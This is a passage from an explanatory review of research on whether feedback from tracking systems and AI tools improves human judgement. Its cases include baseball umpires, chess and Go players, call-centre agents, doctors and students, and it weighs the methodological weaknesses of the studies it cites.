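Yet umpires continued to favour the home team. They called a zone about 0.2 inches wider for its pitchers than for the visitors', and this gap stayed about the same throughout. Umpires also change their zone according to how many balls and strikes the batter has. Some of these biases shrank, and one disappeared, but most did not change.

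Flannagan and colleagues think the biases affect how umpires decide and not how they see the pitch, because otherwise better perception should have reduced them. They add that the league rewarded umpires for overall accuracy, which gave them no particular reason to treat the two teams alike. It would also be hard for an umpire to discover such a bias by himself, because he would have to sort his calls by team and compare hundreds of near misses to notice a difference of a fifth of an inch.

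### Feedback, incentives or practice

The baseball results come closer to showing lasting learning than the tennis results do, because umpires became better at telling strikes from balls on new pitches that they called without the machine's help. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the feedback.

Practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. In *On the Association of Umpire Performance with Age and Experience in MLB*, Post, Li and Zimmerman (2026) found that accuracy and consistency continued to rise between 2015 and 2023, but that in any given year the more experienced umpires did worse than the less experienced ones. Because more experienced umpires also tend to be older, declining eyesight could be hiding some benefit of practice. Long-serving umpires may also have ignored the feedback, since some of them resisted it at first. Flannagan and colleagues found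 that younger umpires improved faster. They estimate that a 30-year-old who starts with a β of 8.5 will improve by 47% over ten years, compared with 25% for a 60-year-old who starts with the same β.

Incentives are harder to rule out because they arrived at almost the same time as the feedback, and every umpire in the league had both. An incentive might make an umpire concentrate harder on each pitch, which would raise his consistency even if he never looked at his results. The league could also have moved the edges of the strike zone simply by instructing umpires to do so. In 2001, before any stadium had these cameras, it told umpires to call more strikes, and the strike rate suddenly rose. But a general instruction can't easily explain a steady rise in consistency over many years, so the detailed feedback probably contributed.

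Umpires also keep most of their improvement over the winter. Between 2008 and 2025, their accuracy rose by 13 percentage points on pitches inside the zone and by 7 points on pitches outside it, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* (2025). FanGraphs' *Umpiring Is About To Get Better* (2024) found that umpires usually start a season slightly worse than they ended the last one. Since 2017, their accuracy from March to May had been only 0.19 points below the average for the full season. They evidently lose a little accuracy during the months without games and soon regain it. But the league resumes its feedback every spring, so nobody knows how much skill umpires would keep without it.

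### A stricter grade in 2025

For about two decades, Major League Baseball allowed umpires a margin of 2 inches around the edge of the strike zone when it graded their calls. In 2025, a new labour agreement cut the margin to three-quarters of an inch, according to CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires, leading to fewer called strikes* (2025). Umpires called fewer strikes at the edges from the first month of the season, though by less than one pitch per game. Pitchers and catchers complained that they were losing the high strike.

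CBS Sports reported that the margin shrank both inside and outside the zone, which made the grading stricter about false balls as well as false strikes. An umpire who is unsure will still be right more often if he says "ball". According to FanGraphs, 68% of the pitches umpires have to call are outside the zone, as are 55% of those near its edge. A reader of the article suggested that the old margin had been entirely outside the zone and so had excused only false strikes. If that is correct, umpires had an even simpler motive to call fewer strikes.

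Over the full season, accuracy on pitches inside the zone fell by 1.7 percentage points, the largest fall in four years of decline. Overall accuracy still reached a record 92.83%, barely above the 92.81% of 2023, so umpires had mostly exchanged one kind of mistake for another. The simplest explanation is that they adjusted to a new standard, since their eyesight can't have changed much over one winter.

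Umpires called more strikes in 2001, when the league asked for them, and fewer in 2025, when the grading changed. Both times they were complying with the league. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the league decides what it wants from its umpires. But a change in their calls right after a new policy is weak evidence that they have become better at judging pitches.

### Challenges to pitch calls in 2026

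In 2026 Major League Baseball introduced the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS), which uses Hawk-Eye cameras to judge a pitch when a player challenges the umpire's call. Each team starts a game with two challenges and keeps those that succeed. According to *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Associated Press, 2026), players made 10,557 challenges in the first season, and 5,686 overturned the call. Catchers succeeded 59% of the time, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

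The 54% covers only calls that players doubted enough to challenge, so it overstates how often umpires are wrong. Players challenged 2.6% of ball-strike calls in the first three weeks, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. The full-season total works out to about 2.3 overturned calls per game. FanGraphs counted 10.9 missed calls per game in 2025. If umpires missed about as many in 2026, roughly four in five of their mistakes were not corrected on the field.

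The overturn rate can't show whether umpires improved during the season either. It was 54% both after three weeks and at the end. Better umpiring would leave players with fewer bad calls to challenge, but players were also learning which calls to challenge, and the two effects could cancel out.

Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) counted 4,452 challenges in the first part of the season. Catchers and pitchers, who challenge called balls, overturned 1,395 calls, while batters, who challenge called strikes, overturned 978. Umpires may have been too reluctant to call strikes, or catchers may simply have a better view of the pitch than batters do.

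### What umpires hear during a game

Umpires can now get feedback during a game. ESPN reporter Jeff Passan said that they can talk through a two-way microphone to the person operating the automated ball-strike system (Fox News, 2026). The operator can tell an umpire that he is calling strikes a little off the plate and should "bring it in a little bit". According to Awful Announcing, this can happen in the middle of an inning.

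Major-league umpires still make the call themselves, and the operator's comment is about their recent pattern of calls, not each pitch. In a minor-league test of "full ABS", the system gave umpires the call on every pitch (Michigan Public, 2025). An umpire who only announces the machine's call isn't making a decision, so there is nothing for feedback to improve.

The comment resembles the message to the loan officer who approved too many risky loans. The umpire learns from it which way his calls are biased but not how to see a pitch more clearly, so it should shift the edge of his strike zone without making his calls near that edge more consistent. Fox News reports that it is unclear how many umpires use the service, how often, or whether they have a choice. If use is voluntary, the most conscientious umpires may use it most, and their calls might have improved without it.

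### Three changes in the same season

Umpires called fewer strikes early in 2026, and by May batters were walking at a record pace. Fox News attributes the fall in strikes to umpires' fear of having calls overturned and to the new strike zone. It also credits the microphone with helping to make umpires more accurate. The fear, the new zone and the microphone could each have changed umpires' calls on its own.

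The strike zone now has an exact definition. *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), from the umpire-rating website UmpScorecards, gives its width as 17 inches, its bottom as 27% of the batter's height and its top as 53.5%. The system checks only where the ball crosses the middle of the plate. Under the old rule, a pitch was a strike if it touched any part of a three-dimensional zone, according to Telemundo Nebraska's *Robot umpires are coming to MLB. Here’s how they work*. A curving pitch that clips the front of that zone but drops below it before the middle of the plate used to be a strike and is now a ball. An umpire could therefore call such pitches differently in 2026 without having learned from past mistakes, since his earlier strike calls were correct under the old rule.

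Fear of correction works differently in baseball than in tennis. A successful challenge usually just changes a ball to a strike or a strike to a ball, so neither mistake forces the umpire to decide arbitrarily what to do about a stopped point, as one can in tennis. Fear of being overruled should therefore push umpires towards the call they expect the machine to make. The baseball writer Jayson Stark, quoted by AARP, predicted this based on experience in the minor leagues. This motive alone doesn't favour balls over strikes, but a smaller strike zone does, and Telemundo Nebraska reports that narrowing the zone led to more walks during testing.

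Detailed records of every call could separate these explanations. If umpires are afraid of being overruled, their calls should change when both teams have run out of challenges, because nobody can overrule them until a team gets another. If the new definition is responsible, the change should be largest on pitches that the old and new definitions classify differently. If the microphone is responsible, calls should change after the operator speaks. A fair test of the microphone would also need similar umpires who heard nothing, because an umpire whose calls have drifted unusually far will often drift back without help.

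### Keeping the accuracy figures apart

Fox News also says umpires became "more accurate than ever" in 2026, but it gives no figure. The Associated Press' full-season numbers cover only challenged calls. A comparison of all calls would need a single definition of accuracy, and the published figures use several. For 2025, CBS Sports reported an accuracy of just over 88% early in the season, and FanGraphs reported 92.83% for the full season. Telemundo Nebraska cites about 94% from UmpScorecards, which used a more lenient definition. Until 2026, UmpScorecards counted a call as wrong only if the tracking data made it more than 90% likely to be wrong, according to its *Accuracy and Expected Stats*.

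In 2026 UmpScorecards began rating umpires against the exact ABS zone, with no margin for error. It estimated that removing the margin would add 1.5 mistakes per hundred calls and that judging old calls by the new zone would add about 0.5 more. An umpire's rating could therefore fall by about two percentage points with no change in their calls, and an umpire whose rating stayed the same would have improved.

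Even with a single definition, overall accuracy depends on which pitches umpires face. In 2025, minor-league umpires were right 93.1% of the time and major-league umpires 92.8%, according to FanGraphs. Yet the major-league umpires were more accurate both on pitches near the edge of the zone (82.2% against 81.6%) and on all other pitches (99.73% against 99.71%). Their overall accuracy was lower because major-league pitchers aim better and throw more pitches near the edge. The minor-league figures also included calls that challenges had already corrected.

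The same problem affects comparisons between 2025 and 2026, because players also changed how they played. Houston's manager, Joe Espada, told the Associated Press that batters had become more selective and that pitchers had to throw into the zone more aggressively. A fair comparison would match pitches by location and score the umpire's call before any challenge against the same zone in both years.

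## Records of people who chose to get AI feedback

Most people who get an AI's opinion of their decisions have asked for it, unlike umpires, who can't opt out of the cameras. This self-selection makes it hard to tell how much the feedback itself helps. A chess player who badly wants to improve will review more of her games with a computer, but she will probably also read more books and solve more puzzles.

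### Free analysis on a chess website

Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied this kind of self-selection in *Who Benefits from AI?*, using Lichess, a free chess website. After a game, players can ask for an analysis by the chess program Stockfish, which rates every move and shows what the best one would have been. This feedback on their decisions is very accurate, because Stockfish is so strong that Magnus Carlsen at his peak would expect to win about 12 games in 1,000 against it.

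Lichess shows whether someone has analysed a game but not who did it. The researchers therefore used games against bots, where the human player is almost certainly the one who requested the analysis. They collected 403,010 games by 52,251 people, up to each person's 50th game. Players asked for feedback on 15% of games, but 71% of players never asked for any.

Players had a 21% chance of analysing a game they had won or drawn, and an 11% chance of analysing one they had lost. Stronger players were more willing than weaker ones to analyse their losses.

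Riedl and Bogert then scored how accurately people played, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 88, with a standard deviation of 6.5. In a simple comparison among each player's own games, each loss a player had analysed was associated with accuracy 0.05 points higher in later games, and each analysed win with accuracy 0.05 points lower. Even taken at face value, these effects are tiny, since ten analysed losses would add only half a point.

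### Correcting for motivation

To separate the effect of feedback from that of motivation, the researchers needed what economists call an instrument, something that changed how much people used the feature but had no other connection with how well they played. A lottery for access would be ideal, but everyone on Lichess has free access, so they used two substitutes. One was whether a player had ever used the feature before, which they took as a sign that the player knew about it. The other was how many games other people analysed on the same day, since a low number might mean the feature wasn't working properly.

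The correction has two steps. A model first uses the instruments to predict whether a player will ask for feedback, which leaves a remainder:

leftover = actual use − predicted use

Riedl and Bogert treat this leftover as mostly motivation. They then add it to the model of how accurately people play:

accuracy = b × past feedback + k × leftover + other influences

If the leftover captures motivation, b is the effect of the feedback itself. The estimate of b was about zero for losses, for wins and for both together. The researchers conclude that motivated players would have learned just as much without the feedback.

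This only works if a player's first use of the feature is unrelated to their progress, apart from any effect of the feedback, and that is hard to believe. Someone who decides to take chess seriously may try the feature the same week they buy a book on openings. Riedl and Bogert acknowledge that first use is "mechanically correlated with learning progress", and they adjust for how long people had been on the site and how many games they had played. Those adjustments can remove steady improvement through practice, but not improvement that comes from a burst of enthusiasm.

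Enthusiasm alone would make the feedback look more useful than it is, so it can't explain a result of zero. But other players may first try the feature when they are stuck, which would make it look useless. Nobody knows which is more common. The second instrument isn't affected by a player's own mood, but it barely predicts who uses the feature, so the correction depends almost entirely on the first.

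Another adjustment could hide a real benefit. The model also adjusts for whether players lost a game they were expected to win, apparently the same game in which their accuracy is measured. If feedback makes people play better, they will lose less often, and adjusting for losses will remove some of the improvement from the estimate.

### How a bad game can look like the start of progress

Despite these doubts about the correction, the simple comparison is still unreliable, because it could show the same pattern even if nobody learned anything and everyone was equally motivated. Suppose a player's accuracy in five games is 88, 88, 82, 88 and 88, and she analyses the third game, which she lost. Her average is 86 up to and including that game and 88 afterwards, so the feedback seems to have helped, although she just had one bad game. If she had instead won the third game with an accuracy of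 94 and analysed that, her average would have fallen from 90 to 88, and the feedback would seem to have harmed her.

One odd game matters less in a longer record, so an effect produced in this way should shrink as the researchers include more games. It does, in a version of the simple comparison that covers nearly all the players:

| Games included per player | Change in accuracy for each loss analysed | Change in accuracy for each win analysed |
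|---|---|---|
| First 30 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| First 50 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| First 70 | +0.03 | −0.01 |

The shrinking could also mean feedback helps most at the start. A fairer comparison would match people who analysed a loss with people who lost just as badly but didn't analyse it.

One of the researchers' checks partly avoids the problem by looking at how about 2,500 of these people played against other humans. The bad game against the bot isn't part of this record, so it can't lower the earlier average. Each analysed loss to a bot was associated with accuracy 0.15 points higher in the games against humans, while analysing wins made no clear difference. The result could reflect real learning that carried over to human opponents, but motivation could also explain it.

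Riedl and Bogert also conclude that free AI feedback widens the gap between strong and weak players, because strong players improved by 0.037 points per analysed game and weak players by 0.021. These figures don't include the correction for motivation, so the feedback may not be the reason strong players improved more.

### Fewer kinds of opening

A chess opening is the sequence of moves that starts the game, and many have names, such as the Sicilian Defence. Riedl and Bogert measured how varied the openings in their data were each day and looked at how this changed after 42 major updates to the site between 2020 and 2023. They classed the 24 updates whose release notes contained the word "analysis" as related to AI feedback, and the other 18 as unrelated.

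Variety was 0.14 standard deviations lower in the 15 days after an update related to feedback than in the 15 days before. It was 0.19 standard deviations higher after unrelated updates and hardly changed around randomly chosen dates. Most players don't know when an update is coming, so self-selection is a much smaller problem here than in the comparison of individual players.

This is the best evidence in the study that the feedback feature itself changed how people play. But sorting updates by a single word is crude, and the analysis doesn't check whether people asked for more feedback after each update. In a separate analysis, players who had received more feedback were also slightly more likely to repeat an opening from their previous five games.

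A loss of variety doesn't show whether people are playing better or worse. Suppose 100 players use ten different openings and then, after AI feedback, all switch to the same one. If it is stronger than the others, they have improved. If it is equally good, they have only become more alike, and if the program overrates it, they have all acquired the same error. Measured variety would fall by the same amount in all three cases. Riedl and Bogert accept that some of the variety may have come from weak play that people were right to give up.

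Convergence can have drawbacks even when every individual gains from it. A player who uses few openings finds it harder to adapt to different opponents, and if everyone abandons an opening, nobody will find out whether the program was wrong about it.

### Chess computers on two sides of Europe

Researchers can reduce self-selection by comparing people whose access depended on something other than their own choice. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, did this with early chess computers, using records of more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Western Europeans could buy the machines from 1977, but Soviet players had no access until 1989, as Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*

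Chess players did better in tournaments against people once they had access to chess computers. Choi and colleagues report that only players weaker than the computers benefited. Where a player lived is a much better instrument than when they first chose to get AI feedback, because it doesn't depend on how keen they were. But Western and Soviet chess also differed in other ways that may have changed over those years.

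Chess computers served mainly as opponents when human partners were scarce. They took advantage of bad moves but didn't identify them. The study is therefore good evidence that training with a machine can improve how people play without it, but weaker evidence about the effects of telling people whether their decisions were good. Gaessler and Piezunka also found that people who practised with computers didn't learn to exploit typically human mistakes, because the computers didn't make them.

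### A whole profession gets better at Go

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. From 2017, free programs of similar strength let professionals review their games and see how much each move raised or lowered their chance of winning. They can't use these programs during tournament games, so every official game is in effect a test of how well they play unaided.

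Choi and colleagues analysed 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals between 2015 and 2019, looking mainly at the first 30 moves of each game, 15 by each player. Before the first of these programs came out in February 2017, the average move lowered a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards this gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30%. Serious errors, which lowered the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points, became a third less common.

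*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million Go moves played since 1950. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

Self-selection is a smaller problem here because both studies compare the same players before and after and find improvement across the profession. If the programs had only attracted players who were going to improve anyway, the profession would have improved no faster than before. Some other change in 2017 could have caused the improvement, but that explanation would have to account for why decades of little progress ended just then.

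*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) uses military service in South Korea as a further check. It looks at male professionals who were conscripts when the Go programs came out and had no access to them for at least six months. The conscripts didn't improve. Compared with them, the other players narrowed their gap to the AI by 0.28 percentage points per move over the first 50 moves. Conscripts also play fewer tournaments and see less of their colleagues, which could explain the difference, but players who had served in 2015, before AlphaGo's victory, had not clearly fallen behind. The men had some choice about when to serve, but they could hardly have planned it around the release of Go software.

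All three studies measure the quality of moves by an AI's estimate of the chance of winning, so a player who had adopted the AI's mistakes would appear to have improved. This flaw is less serious here than it would be in most fields, because these programs beat every human player and their estimates agree to some extent with the results of games between people. In the 2020 study, winners' moves were closer to the AI's standard than losers' moves. Choi and colleagues found that players under 27, who improved more than older players, raised their win rate against them from 53.1% to 58.5%.

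### What the players needed to see

Professional Go players hardly improved in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, although they could study its published games. Shin and colleagues found that the gains came after October 2017, when Leela Zero and similar programs became available. They conclude that people need to see an AI's reasoning, not just its moves.

The programs showed the estimated chance of winning after each possible move and how play was likely to continue, but gave no explanation in words. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said in an interview quoted by Choi and colleagues that the programs "teach us by showing the accurate winning probability with each move". Players could also enter their own games and find out where they had gone wrong, which they couldn't do with AlphaGo's published games. So the improvement may have come from seeing the AI's reasoning,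 getting feedback on their own decisions, or both.

### Better judgement or a better memory

The players could also have improved by memorising the AI's usual openings. Choi and colleagues found that players chose the program's top move more often after 2017, but either memorisation or better judgement would produce that increase. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, which describes the same trend, suggests that people may be copying the AI's solutions and passing them on.

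Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memorised moves wouldn't help. About 60% of moves differed from the AI's first choice, and these moves got better too. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence not seen before in the records, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved. Players also replied better immediately after an opponent had departed from the AI's best line.

These results make it very unlikely that players only replayed memorised sequences. Players could still have relied partly on memory, because a position that is new as a whole can contain a familiar pattern in one corner. The programs also show how to answer inferior moves, so players could have memorised some of those replies.

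Feedback has taught a player something that transfers when she can recognise a pattern in a new position and respond well, even if she can't explain why the move works. If she had only memorised sequences, she would have learned something much narrower, since they stop being useful as soon as an opponent plays an unexpected move.

Shin and colleagues also found that games began to depart earlier from all previously recorded sequences of moves. Before 2016, the moves that made a game new in this way were clearly worse than other moves, but afterwards they were almost as good. Professionals could therefore play less like earlier generations while playing more like the AI.

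### Where the improvement stops

The gains were smaller later in each game. The 2020 study found improvement in roughly the first 50 moves but no obvious improvement in moves 51 to 140, where people had the most room to improve. Choi and colleagues report a similar pattern when comparing younger and older players. The younger group's extra improvement was 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves, but 0.050 over the first 180. If most games lasted 180 moves, the extra improvement after move 30 was about 0.02 points per move.

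Openings resemble one another, so a lesson from one game is likely to be useful in the next. By the middle of a game, the stones interact in ways that may never recur, so players have to work out what to do. That pattern is more consistent with players having learned what good early positions look like than with a general improvement in their reasoning.

It is also possible that the middle of the game has become harder. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly unsettled fights in different parts of the board affect one another. Professionals' games have been more entangled since 2016, and people tend to make more errors as these fights accumulate. If players face harder positions but make the same number of mistakes on average, they have improved.

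However, the complexity of professional games started to rise around 2008, when Go programs were far weaker than professionals, so AI feedback can't explain the whole rise. Comparing moves in equally complex positions before and after 2017 would be more informative, because it could show whether players had improved at the hardest part of the game.

### When an assistant in a call centre breaks down

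Chess and Go players study with an AI and then compete without it, but office workers usually keep the AI switched on, so nobody sees what they could do alone. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found an exception in records of 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant increased the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

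Agents sometimes had to work without the assistant because of a technical fault. These outages were similar to the unaided tests that researchers run in experiments. Agents were more productive during outages than they had been before they got the assistant, so they had apparently learned something from using it. They couldn't choose when an outage happened, which removes one way self-selection could have distorted the result.

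Practice could explain some of this, so the comparison has to include similar agents who hadn't received the assistant yet. Such agents were available because the assistant was introduced gradually.

Productivity also doesn't show what agents learned from the assistant. An agent might work faster during an outage because she has learned to diagnose problems, or because she remembers a few of the assistant's stock replies. Only the ability to diagnose would help much with an unfamiliar problem. Agents might also work faster while repeating mistakes they picked up from the assistant. Researchers could check for this by adapting Vicente and Matute's test to the outages, using a kind of problem the assistant had often gotten wrong.

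More such evidence would be useful, because even large trials tend to measure only what people do with the AI's help. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with customer-service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. An AI assistant made the agents faster and raised the ratings customers gave them. The agents whose ratings had been lowest gained the most. The study leaves to future research whether the agents were learning or losing skills.

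The outages also provide little evidence about decision feedback, because the assistant in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study gave advice while agents were still working on a problem. In several of the experiments described earlier, people who had received that kind of help did worse on their own afterwards. The call-centre agents may have done better because customers would usually tell them if a suggested fix failed, and they could learn from that whatever the AI had advised. People who get a chatbot's feedback on a finished decision often have no such check, so the call-centre results can't show whether agents would learn as much from an AI that only judged their conversations afterwards.

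## What pooled studies say about feedback in general

There are still few studies of AI that only judges finished decisions. Feedback from people and from simpler software has a much longer history, and researchers have pooled hundreds of studies of it. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, usually giving more weight to the larger or more precise ones. Because the studies measure different things, it first puts their results on a common scale, often

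effect size = (average score with feedback − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

### Feedback that makes people do worse

In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, enough to put a typical person who received it ahead of about 66% of those who didn't. But more than a third of the interventions lowered performance.

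These figures imply that the effects varied widely. If they followed a bell curve with an average of 0.41 and a third of them were below zero, their standard deviation would be about 0.95, more than twice the average. Small studies vary by chance, but Kluger and DeNisi found that neither chance nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain the harmful results. The second finding fits the perceptual experiments described earlier, where flattering scores helped people in one task and discouraging scores helped in another.

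Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is that feedback changes what people pay attention to. According to the summary of their theory in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025), feedback works best when it directs attention to the task or the effort the task needs, and often does harm when it directs attention to the self. If an AI tells a loan officer that she overlooks existing debts, she can check for them in the next application, but if it tells her that she is one of the bank's most careless lenders, she may worry about her job instead.

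Kluger and DeNisi later called feedback a "double-edged sword", and research since then supports that description better than it supports their theory. According to Kaliisa and colleagues, Wisniewski and colleagues (2019) pooled 435 studies with more than 61,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.48. The effects again varied widely, depending partly on what the feedback contained. Feedback also improved cognitive and motor skills more than it improved motivation or behaviour. These findings don't directly test whether attention to the self causes the harm. Kluger and DeNisi called their theory preliminary, and they tested it by comparing studies that differed in many other ways.

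Kaliisa and colleagues suggest that AI might be good at keeping attention on the task because it can avoid emotionally charged replies. But they describe a study by Guo and Wang (2024) in which ChatGPT's comments on student essays contained more praise than teachers' comments, while teachers asked more questions.

This explanation leaves out whether the feedback is accurate. "Look harder at self-employed applicants" directs the officer's attention to the task, and she could act on it immediately. But it would make her decisions worse if the self-employed repay as reliably as anyone else.

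### Audits of doctors' decisions

Some of the best evidence about professionals comes from randomised trials of "audit and feedback" in health care. In these trials, researchers measure how often a doctor follows a professional standard, then tell her the result. The latest version of *Audit and feedback* (2026), a review by the health research organisation Cochrane, covers 292 such trials. The evidence runs to June 2020, so it predates today's chatbots.

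The main results come from 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback. The share of cases in which professionals did what the standard recommended rose by a median of 2.7 percentage points. The weighted average was 6.2 points, with an uncertainty range of 4.1 to 8.2. Doctors who had followed a guideline for 60 of every 100 patients would follow it for about 63 to 66 after feedback. In about a quarter of the results, practice stayed the same or got worse.

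Feedback tended to have larger effects when professionals had started from a low level and when it came with other support, such as training or reminders. Effects were also larger when the feedback

- covered the individual's own work and not the team's
- compared it with a benchmark or with the best-performing colleagues
- involved a respected colleague whom the recipient already knew
- included discussion as well as written results
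- came with a specific plan for improvement.

The benefit of a specific plan fits Kluger and DeNisi's theory, because a plan directs attention to the task. The benefit of comparison with top performers fits less well, because being ranked against colleagues seems likely to make people think about themselves, though it may also show them what is achievable. Comparison with the average colleague had no significant effect.

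Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects in the Cochrane review, although the reviewers had expected it to work better. Doctors may stop reading the reports, or researchers may repeat feedback mainly where habits are hard to change. Most of these findings come from comparing different trials, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. Trials that tested two kinds of feedback against each other do support feedback that compares people with their peers over feedback that doesn't.

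The larger problem for judging whether doctors learned anything is that Cochrane collected results only for the practices the feedback targeted, most often prescribing and ordering tests. Suppose a doctor is told after an audit that she gives antibiotics to too many patients with colds. She could meet the target by learning to recognise which coughs need antibiotics, or by prescribing fewer to everyone who coughs, including people with pneumonia. Her figures for colds would improve either way, just as the loan officer's default rate fell when she became stricter with everyone. To tell the difference, researchers would also have to count the patients who needed antibiotics and didn't get them, and check her decisions about illnesses the audit didn't cover.

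The same limit applies to *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, which pooled six trials of feedback meant to reduce care of little value to patients. The feedback cut the odds of such care by about 18%, although the evidence was weak and the true effect could be close to zero. If doctors had been ordering a needless test for 40% of patients, an 18% cut in the odds would lower that share to about 35%. The typical follow-up was a year, which is long enough to test whether a change lasts, but only if the feedback stopped well before the year ended.

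### Teams of people and AI

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI, people working alone and the AI alone. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed these studies to see whether the result depended on people having a chance to learn.

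They looked at outcome feedback, which here means showing people the correct answer after a case. Only 10 of the 74 studies provided it.

The table gives the estimated advantage of the combination over the better of the two alone, in standard deviations, with uncertainty ranges in brackets. A negative number means the combination did worse.

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
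| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| AI gave no explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

Explanations were associated with clearly worse results when people never learned the correct answers. When people did learn them, the person and the AI together tended to do better than either alone. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only if people can find out when to believe them.

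That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The most encouraging figure, 0.30, comes from only 24 of the review's 370 results, from no more than five studies, and its range includes zero. A single study of image classification supplied about half of all the results with outcome feedback. Across all studies, the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback made a difference as if it made none. Among studies with explanations, the data were 21 times as likely, which is much stronger evidence that there was a difference, but not evidence of what caused it.

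No study in the review compared people who received feedback with people who didn't, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as using tasks that are easier to learn. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that human-AI combinations did well when people were better than the AI at the start, so a few tasks of that kind among the feedback studies could produce a similar pattern. Berger and colleagues adjusted for every study characteristic recorded in the original review, and the direction of the results didn't change, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded characteristics. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing at random who would see the correct answers.

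Even if outcome feedback does improve these human-AI combinations, people may only be learning when to rely on the AI, since the studies scored them while they were still using it. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues found trial-by-trial data, people came to agree more with a better-performing AI when they had useful information about it.

### AI feedback in education

Most meta-analyses of AI feedback concern students, and many compare AI with a human teacher or classmate. Kaliisa and colleagues pooled 41 studies with 4,813 students, mostly in language and writing courses. In the 11 papers that compared scores after feedback, students who received it from an AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than those who received it from a person. The range of −0.11 to 0.60 includes zero, so they describe AI feedback as potentially as effective as human feedback. But the range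 also includes a fairly large advantage for AI, so the result doesn't establish that the two are equal. The comparison also can't show whether either was better than no feedback.

"AI" in these studies mostly means older software. Twenty of the 41 used programs with fixed rules, such as grammar checkers, and only five used generative AI.

Writing studies also make it easy to confuse help with learning. A 2023 meta-analysis by Fleckenstein and colleagues found that automated feedback improved writing by 0.55 standard deviations across 20 studies. According to ASCD's *How effective is AI in giving writing feedback*, the studies measured either students' revisions or their work on new tasks. A student who corrects the commas a program has marked will hand in a better draft even if she has learned nothing about commas.

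The measured effect of feedback may depend on when students are tested. Kaliisa and colleagues report that Azevedo and Bernard (1995) reviewed studies of feedback in computer-based teaching and found an average effect of 0.80 in 22 studies that tested students immediately and 0.35 in nine that tested them after a delay. Part of the benefit may have faded, although the two sets of studies could also have differed in other ways.

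Studies of programming courses separate aided from unaided results most clearly. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of students who learned with or without generative AI and then took an exam.

| AI during the exam | Advantage of students who had learned with AI | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
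| Allowed | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| Not allowed | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |

Only three of the ten studies allowed AI in the exam, so the first figure is imprecise. The second figure is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. These students could use AI to write code for them, so the results are weak evidence about feedback on finished work. But they do show that the combined average of 0.14 would mislead someone who wanted to know what students could do alone.

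Meta-analyses that don't separate tests taken with AI from tests taken without it can report much larger benefits. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, checked the studies behind two influential meta-analyses about ChatGPT. Deng and colleagues (2025) had reported an average effect of 0.70, and Wang and Fan (2025) one of 0.87. The ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test in seven of the 48 comparisons that directly tested students' work in Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis, and in eight of 36 in Wang and Fan's. In one study, students had to translate a text, and only the ChatGPT group could use the chatbot to do it. The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper in April 2026 because discrepancies had reduced the editors' confidence in it.

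Lawson and colleagues also found that both groups clearly had similar teaching methods, practice and time in only six of 63 comparisons in the first meta-analysis and three of 46 in the second. Many papers didn't describe the lessons well enough to tell. Where the methods clearly differed, they nearly always favoured the ChatGPT group, which might get feedback or help with problems while the other group got none. Such a comparison can reasonably test whether some feedback is better than none, but it can't show that the feedback needed to come from an AI. If the ChatGPT group also practised more, the comparison can't even show that the feedback helped.

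*Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticises the habit of treating better performance as learning. It cites a study in which students wrote better feedback for one another with an AI's help, but the improvement shrank once they no longer had the AI.

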